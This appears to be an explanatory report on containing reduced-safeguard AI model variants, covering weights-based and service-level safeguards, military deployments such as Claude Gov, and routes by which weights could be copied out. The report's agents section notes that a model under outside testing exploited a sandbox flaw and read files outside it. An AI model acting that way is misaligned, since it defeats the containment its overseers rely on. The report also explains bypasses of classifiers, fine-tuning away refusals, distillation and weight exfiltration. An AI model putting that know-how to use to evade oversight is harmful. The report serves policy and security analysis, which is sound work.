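# Containing AI model variants without safeguards to a single deployment

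## What is a model variant without safeguards, and what would containing it mean?

Companies that develop large AI models normally add safeguards that limit what the models will do. A public chatbot declines to help build a weapon, for example, and the company that runs it may block the question before it reaches the model. Some work needs fewer limits: security teams want to attack their own systems before criminals do, armed forces and intelligence agencies have tasks that ordinary usage rules forbid, and a developer's testers need to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. For these purposes, developers make or run reduced-safeguard variants, which are versions of a model with some or all safeguards removed or switched off.

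The developer usually intends such a variant for a single deployment, meaning one installation on defined machines, for defined users and a defined purpose. Containment means keeping the variant's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its use and its effects inside that deployment. How hard this is depends on what the developer changed to make the variant, because only some safeguards are part of the model itself.

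### Weights, and where the safeguards sit

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, until the network's output is useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model, and can also change its behaviour by training it further on a small set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

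Some safeguards are part of the model's weights. After the first round of training, developers reward the model for good answers and penalise harmful ones, and it learns to refuse certain requests. This tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, not in a separate list of forbidden topics. Copying the weights therefore copies the tendency too, and anyone able to retrain them can weaken it.

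Other safeguards are separate from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such arrangement for requests related to hacking. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the flagged request in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the text that the service puts before each conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. When it launched the previous version, Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days,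 so that it could look for attacks that unfold across many requests. It also counts access controls among its safeguards.

All of this is software outside the weights, on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. Even the probe, which reads the model's internals, is a separate program that someone running a copy of the weights could leave out.

Contracts add usage rules, which set out what customers may do. These rules do not change the model's answers, and the developer enforces them by controlling access. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may throttle, suspend or end the access of a customer that breaks the rules. This works only if Anthropic finds out and the customer still depends on its service.

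One deployment can have all of these layers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified US military work, with a safety-trained model, classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and contract terms against uses such as domestic surveillance. OpenAI also says that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with those laboratories, made the claim during a public dispute over military contracts, and gave no details. If the claim is right, some customers have been using models with little protection beyond the contract terms.

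### Three ways to make a variant

A developer can loosen a model's safeguards by changing its weights. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less often in legitimate security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August. These models still come with checks on who uses them and how.

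A helpful-only model goes further, because the developer trains it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Such models mostly stay inside the laboratory. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test how well the model could run an automated influence campaign, since testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the research group FAR.AI measured how much dangerous capability refusals hide. It defined a model's effective dangerous capability as the share of hazardous-knowledge questions the model answers correctly, multiplied by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. A hypothetical model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies 5% of the time scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, it scores 0.76.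 FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights on chemistry questions and found that the score after removing safeguards grew with model size. Multiple-choice chemistry questions are a crude measure of the ability to do harm, but the result suggests that losing an unsafeguarded model is more serious when the model is stronger.

The developer can also leave the weights alone and switch off safeguards in the surrounding service for one customer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the clearest case, because Anthropic states that they have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the public product, with extra blocks on biology and hacking, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. A developer can also lift only certain safeguards. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the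 hacking ones on. The model's trained refusals stay in place, and Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models did. One passage of the system card loosely describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it can only mean those in the surrounding service.

Finally, the developer can waive usage rules. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may sign contracts with selected government bodies that permit uses such as foreign intelligence analysis, while its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain. As of March 2026, this applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower step on Anthropic's own scale of model risk. A waiver changes neither the model nor the service, so it is a "variant" only in a loose sense. It belongs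 here because customers and governments often ask for "fewer guardrails" without specifying which sort they mean. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, distinguished two demands the government might make in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It might demand Claude without the contractual restrictions but with the model unchanged, or it might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions.

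The three changes are independent. For example, vetted security customers who get relaxed classifiers from Anthropic must still follow its full usage policy, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to verified users.

### One request under each arrangement

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a security team that asks the model for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known software flaw, to check that the team's fix holds. With ordinary GPT-5.5, a classifier flags and blocks the conversation. If the request gets through, the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For a verified defender, OpenAI relaxes the classifiers, and GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and its documentation.

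The team then asks the model to run the attack against a live machine. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified defender, and proposes a check limited to systems the team owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the responses differ largely because GPT-5.5-Cyber is more permissive.

This example does not fit the three kinds of variant perfectly. OpenAI attributes the verified defender's better service to fewer classifier refusals, but in the example the model itself also stops refusing, and OpenAI does not explain why. A line in the system prompt stating that the user is verified could have this effect without any change to the weights.

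A waiver alone would not have helped the team. If its contract had allowed attacks on live machines but the service had stayed at the default setting, the classifier would still have blocked the request. Waivers matter for requests that no technical safeguard catches. An agency that wants summaries of foreign-language documents for intelligence purposes may find that the ordinary model does this well and that only the contract forbids it.

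Of these arrangements, only fine-tuning creates a new file that can leak, and the variant still refuses less on whatever machine runs it. The developer stores the new weights either in full or as an adapter, a small file of changes that is combined with the base model to produce the variant. Relaxed classifiers are a setting on a customer's account, and a waiver is a clause in a contract.

Copying is still a risk when a variant is made by switching off a classifier. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a thief who took the public model's files would also have Mythos 5.1, with no classifier or monitoring. The trained refusals would remain, but a capable thief could try to train them away. A leaked helpful-only model would save the thief that step, which matters more the harder the step is. Switching off the classifier for a customer does not add to this risk as long as the model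 runs only on the developer's machines. If the developer installs the weights on the customer's hardware, there is another copy to guard, whether or not the model was trained to refuse.

### Why a copied model differs from a stolen machine

A military or security variant can be copied, unlike a piece of restricted equipment such as an armoured vehicle. If someone steals the vehicle, the owner can see that it is gone. The thief has only one, needs fuel and spare parts for it, and loses it if the police find it.

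A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so it performs just as well, and so does a copy of that copy. Making one takes some storage and network time, whereas training the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The original stays in place, so an inventory will not reveal a theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim may never discover that its weights were copied.

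The largest difference is in recovery. Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can call back all the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but people who have already saved it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot send a fix to those copies. With a hosted model, the developer can cut off access because customers send requests to its service and have no weights of their own. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it.

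A large model needs expensive chips to run, so not everyone who obtains a leaked variant's files can run it at scale at a given time. But this doesn't reduce the number of copies, and someone who lacks the chips today can rent them or wait until they can get them.

### The four claims inside "containment"

Promising to keep a variant in one deployment means claiming that no copy of the weights will leave, that nobody outside the deployment will use the variant, that nobody will rebuild it elsewhere, and that its actions will not reach systems outside the deployment. Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true, and each requires different evidence.

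When most people think of containment, they have the claim about copies in mind. It covers theft by a foreign intelligence service, an engineer's forgotten backup, and a customer's decision to install the variant at a second site. The last two count even though no enemy is involved, because a deployment is defined by its machines and purpose as well as its owner.

People can use a variant without authorisation even if nobody copies it. An outsider could log in with a borrowed password, or an authorised user could submit requests for a colleague in another department. This is the main risk for a variant that consists of relaxed classifiers, because only the account distinguishes the privileged customer from others. OpenAI responded by requiring individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security from June 2026. It has also warned that it may restrict uses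 of such models that it cannot observe, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who is making requests and why.

People who have never had access to the deployment may still be able to rebuild the variant. Someone with another copy of the base model, or with a comparable open-weight model, can try to fine-tune away the refusals and produce an equivalent. Another route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains the other's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. Guards, locks and encryption at the original site protect the variant's own files and perhaps its outputs, but they don't affect what a stranger does with a different model, so the deployment's operator cannot prevent rebuilding on its own.

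The claim about actions arises because many models now work as agents that run programs, browse the web and operate other software. An agent can affect a computer outside its deployment without its weights moving there. Developers usually confine agents under test to a sandbox, a closed-off environment on a computer. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it, although the weights had not moved and the person using the model was an authorised tester. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

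## Who has such variants, and who can watch or stop them?

The variants with the fewest safeguards mostly stay with the companies that make them. Customers get versions with some safeguards reduced, which run on systems ranging from the developer's own cloud to classified military networks. Developers publish a fair amount about their commercial programmes but very little about their military ones, so the best evidence on military variants comes from a lawsuit and a freedom-of-information case.

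### Helpful-only models and outside testers

Developers make helpful-only models at several stages of training to track how dangerous a model is becoming. Anthropic, for example, tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. A laboratory may hold several helpful-only versions of each model it sells. It keeps them on machines it owns or rents, and it can log what its staff ask and delete the files at any time. But usually only the laboratory checks on them, and outsiders generally can't tell how many employees have access or whether anyone reads the logs.

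Outside evaluators may also get access to such variants. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised selected US government bodies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the evaluators. It did not specify whether the evaluators would get helpful-only versions, or whose machines the models would run on. If the models run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can read the evaluators' requests and close their account. If the evaluators have the model files, Anthropic has to trust them to guard the files and later delete them. Some testing has already taken place in government facilities. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its lawsuit against the US government, the company worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

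### Vetted customers on the developer's service

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that screen for hacking, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations received an earlier Mythos preview.

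The classifiers make a large difference. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when the classifiers blocked its answers, although nobody was trying to get around them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable hacking model in the world at the time.

Customers use both models as a hosted service, either directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, and do not receive the weights. Anthropic requires all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic on those companies' platforms, so it can look back at what a Mythos 5 customer asked even where no classifier blocks the request. It deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, so there may be no record of misuse discovered two months later.

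Anthropic can also switch the models off, as it did in June 2026. After a US export order barred foreign nationals from using them, Anthropic suspended both models for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and during the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A developer that runs its own service can make such a fix for all its customers within weeks.

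OpenAI, too, offers its cyber models as a service, and it holds the weights and controls the accounts. It blocks malicious work such as stealing passwords or spreading malware, even for verified defenders using GPT-5.5. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber first to a limited group of defenders of critical infrastructure, with stricter identity checks, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses.

But OpenAI can see a request without knowing whether it is legitimate. In its example of a test attack on a live machine, the company could read the target's address but could not tell from the text whether the user had the owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that wider access depends on more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It also lets organisations vouch for the security of their own login systems, and then relies partly on them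 to keep other people out.

### Claude Gov on classified networks

Anthropic's ordinary models can hinder government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for military and intelligence customers and announced them in June 2025. It said that these models refuse less when they handle classified information, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude Gov also refuses less on military operations and threat analysis, and it described a version fine-tuned for classified networks.

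The fullest account of the arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit over the government labeling it a supply-chain risk. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov replaces commercial Claude's classifiers with a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

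The usage rules were looser too. By January 2026 the policy for the Department's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Few readers of Anthropic's public page on exceptions would have expected this, because the page keeps the ban on malicious cyber operations, though Anthropic may not count a government's own operations as malicious. The court found that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

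Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Department or to a main defence contractor. After that, it cannot read the prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. A delivered model stays fixed, so any change requires Anthropic to train a complete replacement. The Department and outside cloud companies test the replacement before the Department approves it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

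It is less clear who can open the weight files. Anthropic may hand a model to a contractor, and the Department gets Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. Officials have less opportunity to copy the weights if they can only send requests to a contractor's server than if the Department stores the files itself.

Anthropic's inability to see how its tools are used has had consequences. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that a reporter asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei said he did not know.

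The technical facts come mainly from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could do, because the government had argued that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the Department knows its own systems and had good reason to contradict the declaration, and it didn't. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration without that claim, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". Since the Department has dropped its objection, it is reasonable to accept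 Anthropic's claim that it has no remote control over Claude Gov.

The Department still worried about updates. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version by secretly training it to misbehave. The district court saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of this, though it accepted that many defence software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. It ruled for the government in September 2026, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

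A developer can have a great deal of influence over a model before delivery but none afterwards. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less than other versions of Claude, even though trained refusals are the only safeguard under its control that will still work once the model is on a classified network. If Anthropic wants Claude Gov to refuse something, it has to train that refusal in before delivery.

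### OpenAI's terms with the Department of War

OpenAI says it kept much more control when it agreed in February 2026 to serve the Department's classified networks. It says the service is cloud-only, and that it runs its own classifiers there and decides which safeguards to use. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also said it would not install its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one on board a drone.

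According to OpenAI, this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, though its public account does not describe a technical way to shut the model down. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use the service, which is a rare published boundary between military deployments.

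The contract terms are looser than the technical ones. They allow all lawful purposes and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule covers the remaining cases, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is probably true of a weapon that must work without a network connection. But a model in a cloud can still help people choose targets, and OpenAI would have to detect that from the requests.

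Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Department's business to OpenAI, called the promised safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Later that year The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. An amendment dated 27 February confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might show what OpenAI can see and stop.

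Another document from the lawsuit appears to conflict with OpenAI's promise. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The document defined these as models with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI appears to have agreed to an expanded P00003.

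OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Department, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Department spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and some days later said the document was not the final version.

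The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, since OpenAI itself says the Department proposed the wording, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide one. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though the documents came from the government.) The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, so some work on a military model seems to have stayed in the deal. The text under that heading might settle whether OpenAI agreed, but the government redacted all of it.

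Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It may not, because a developer can train a model to refuse very little and still monitor its use, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI could supply a model like that without breaking its promise about "guardrails off" models, at least if the promise is read narrowly.

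### Google and xAI

Google and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed in 2026 to put their models on classified networks. The released papers do not show who holds the weights there or whether either company can see the prompts. They contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but they come from the July 2025 prototype deals and their later amendments. Such a section would be more likely to appear in the classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September 2026.

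The permitted uses are probably broad. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all of the Department's contracts for AI services. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reports that Google and OpenAI have accepted "any lawful government purpose". Hegseth had also told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. A supplier that asked for the power to switch off its model would presumably face the same objection.

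A custom military version does not necessarily have reduced safeguards. In September 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its platform for about 3 million staff, which already had a secured version of Google's Gemini. TechRadar describes tools for routine office work that keep military data away from the systems that analyse consumers' data, and mentions no change in what the models refuse to do. If the Pentagon put a reduced-safeguard variant on this platform, it would technically be a single deployment, but that would offer little reassurance with so many users.

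### From the provider's cloud to the field

The table sets the arrangements side by side. Several entries rest on the developer's own description.

| Arrangement | Safeguards reduced | Who has the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | Trained refusals | The developer, possibly some evaluators | The developer, if it hosts the model | The developer, if it hosts the model |
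| Mythos 5 | Hacking classifiers | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic, usually for 30 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusals and classifier blocks on security work | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude Gov | Some refusals, real-time blocking, some usage rules | The Department or its contractors | Not Anthropic | The Department or its contractors |
| OpenAI's classified service | None removed, by OpenAI's account | In a cloud, with operator undisclosed | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI can end the contract |
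| Google and xAI on classified networks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Claude Gov and OpenAI's service both run on classified networks. Anthropic sees nothing of how its model is used there, but OpenAI says it can check for violations. If OpenAI is right, a developer can still monitor a model on a government cloud, but it needs cleared staff and the customer's consent to run its classifiers inside the network. Even then, monitoring probably does less to protect other customers than it does on a public service, where a developer can learn from an attack on one customer and protect all the others. An engineer who finds misuse on a classified network may not be allowed to show the example to colleagues outside.

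If the developer cannot monitor how a variant is used, the customer has to. A military customer has good reasons to stop foreign spies from stealing the weights, and it has more physical security than most companies. It has less reason to stop itself from installing the variant at a second base or lending it to another agency. The contract is then the only outside check, and Anthropic could learn of a breach of Claude Gov's terms only if somebody reported it.

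The gap may widen under a plan described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. A copy of a company's model would learn from secret material, such as surveillance reports, inside an accredited data centre. Company staff would see the data only rarely, and only with clearance. Because the variant's weights could themselves reveal secrets, the government would guard them more closely, but the developer might no longer be allowed to examine its own model.

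At a disconnected site, whose computers have no link to outside networks, the customer needs a complete working copy of the model's weights. The developer could not suspend the model as Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and the model would keep running after the contract ended unless the customer turned it off. Someone would have to carry in any new safeguards, and the customer would have to agree to install them. Anthropic's position would differ little from its position with Claude Gov today. The bigger change is that no outside cloud company would run the machines. Such a company has its own staff and logs, and might notice if somebody copied a very large file or set up a second installation.

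The customer at a disconnected site can still restrict physical access to the model and shut it down. With devices in the field, even the customer starts to lose that control. Each vehicle or drone carries its own copy of the weights, probably of a smaller model, since the largest ones need more chips than a drone can carry. Soldiers can lose these devices, and enemies can capture them. If a captured device has no working connection, its owner cannot shut it down remotely, and any record of what the model did may be stored only on the device.

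## How could the weights be copied out of the deployment?

By the time a variant is deployed, its weights have usually been on several other machines. The developer trains the model on one cluster, stores it on another system, sends it to the customer or a cloud company, and probably keeps a backup. Anyone who can read one of those copies can copy the weights without access to the deployment.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), is the usual reference on how weights could be copied out. It lists 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as stealing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product or, in the most extreme case, sending soldiers into the data centre. The researchers interviewed about 30 people from AI companies, the security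 industry and government. They listed an attack only if they found a real case, or if the experts thought it likely or knew of cases that weren't public. Most of the real cases involve other kinds of data, because few attacks on weights are publicly known.

### From the training cluster to the scrapheap

Training software saves the weights periodically so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a model that someone could run, and a laboratory that also makes helpful-only versions has more of them. Many insiders have access at this stage because researchers need to run, test and retrain the models. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

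An insider may help a foreign government without knowing it. A recruiter can pose as anybody and choose a story that fits the employee's views, for example that the company should be more open or that AI is advancing too fast.

Attackers can also get in through software from suppliers, since laboratories build their training systems largely from other people's code. In December 2022, attackers put a malicious component into a test release of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and it extracted sensitive data from machines that installed it. Code installed this way can often read weights too.

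The finished model then goes into storage, where administrators and sometimes a cloud company's staff can reach it. If somebody has set the permissions wrongly, a thief may not need to break in. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token (a kind of digital key) gave wider access than its creator intended. A leading model's weights take up a few terabytes, so a similar mistake could expose several complete models. RAND was also worried about "break glass" access, which lets certain staff open encrypted data in an emergency or for a legal request. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts gets past many other defences.

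Next, somebody has to move the weights to the machines that will run them. Encryption protects the files on the way, but the recipient must be able to decrypt them, and the transfer software may leave temporary copies at either end. For a disconnected site, a person has to carry the weights in on a drive, which can be lost. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick containing the airport's confidential security plans in the street. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) nonetheless prefer drives for the most sensitive models. Their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would let large volumes of data leave a protected zone only on encrypted physical media, because a network link fast enough for an authorised transfer of weights is also fast enough for a theft.

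To answer requests, the serving machines load the weights into their chips' memory, normally without encryption. An attacker who takes control of such a machine can read them. If the customer runs the machines, its own engineers may have that control as part of their jobs. The operator can't disconnect the machine completely, because it has to receive requests and send back answers. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read what another had left in memory, potentially including weights. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that criminals already scan the internet for unprotected model servers, although to use the models for free, not to copy the weights. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising the Financial Times, expects attackers to target the customised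 models that companies host themselves.

Backups and copies made for convenience are probably the easiest to overlook. An engineer at the customer's site might copy the variant to a test machine to track down a fault, another team might ask for its own installation, or an administrator might add the folder to the nightly backup. These people mean no harm, but they put the variant in places that the security team may not know about and has not protected. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an employee kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop that was stolen. If engineers made extra copies of Claude Gov, Anthropic would not see them.

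When the customer retires the variant, it has to delete every copy. RAND cites several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Frequent updates add to the work, since each new version of Claude Gov leaves an old one to delete. The customer can say it has deleted the copies, but a developer with no access to the site has little way to check.

Disconnecting a site from the internet removes many of these routes, but not all. ESET, a security company, identified 17 malware toolkits over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, and suspected state involvement in all of them. Many classified networks run automated tests to check whether they are isolated, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside occurred about 300 times a year. Most of these lapses were probably too brief for copying out terabytes of weights,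 but an intruder could use one to steal a password or an encryption key.

### The five security levels, and where laboratories stand

RAND sorted attackers into five classes and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class against an average technology company with basic security. It then defined five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop.

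| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, or skilled groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Intelligence services that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
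| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of exceptional operations |

Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and did not believe off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

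A security level applies to a particular system, so copies of the same model can have different levels. If a laboratory protects a variant at SL3 and the customer protects its copy at SL2, a crime syndicate will find the customer easier to attack. A forgotten backup inside the laboratory is also an easier target if it is less protected than the main copy.

AI laboratories have published only incomplete information about the security levels they have reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which sets security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For models that could automate AI research, Google recommends SL4 but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels and not the specific measures, so an outsider could not simply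 check its security against RAND's published lists of measures. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

SL5 is still a goal, which the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that produced Thiergart and colleagues' draft, wants laboratories to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The group is planning for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it. The draft covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, so it would not suit a public chatbot, but a classified deployment is closer to what it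 covers. Its building rules draw on the US government's standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and some customers for military variants probably work in such rooms already.

For Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts and industry leaders ranked what AI security most needs. Confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected part of a chip where the machine's owner cannot read it, came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Both would help to protect a variant in a customer's building, and their place on the list suggests that they are not yet in general use. (Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit if others acted on the list.)

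On this evidence, a customer should not assume that a leading laboratory could keep its weights from a state that badly wanted them. If such a state has reason to want a variant, for example because it shows what the US military can do, the same caution applies to every site that holds a copy.

### How long a copy takes

The size of the weights gives defenders some help, because a thief on the network has to move a very large file without anyone noticing. A simple formula gives the time this takes:

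time = size ÷ (compression × outbound bandwidth)

The time needed to copy the weights out depends on the size of the file, how much the thief can compress it, and the outbound bandwidth, which is the rate at which data can leave the deployment. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an uncompressed terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 93 days, or about 23 days if the thief can compress the file fourfold.

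How fast a thief could copy the weights over the network depends on how much data they can send without setting off an alarm, which may be a tiny share of the line's capacity. Some security plans therefore cap the outgoing rate in hardware. If the variant is stored as an adapter, which is much smaller than a full set of weights, a thief who already had the base model could take it far sooner. Network limits don't slow down someone standing next to the machine, who could copy a terabyte to a fast portable drive in under an hour.

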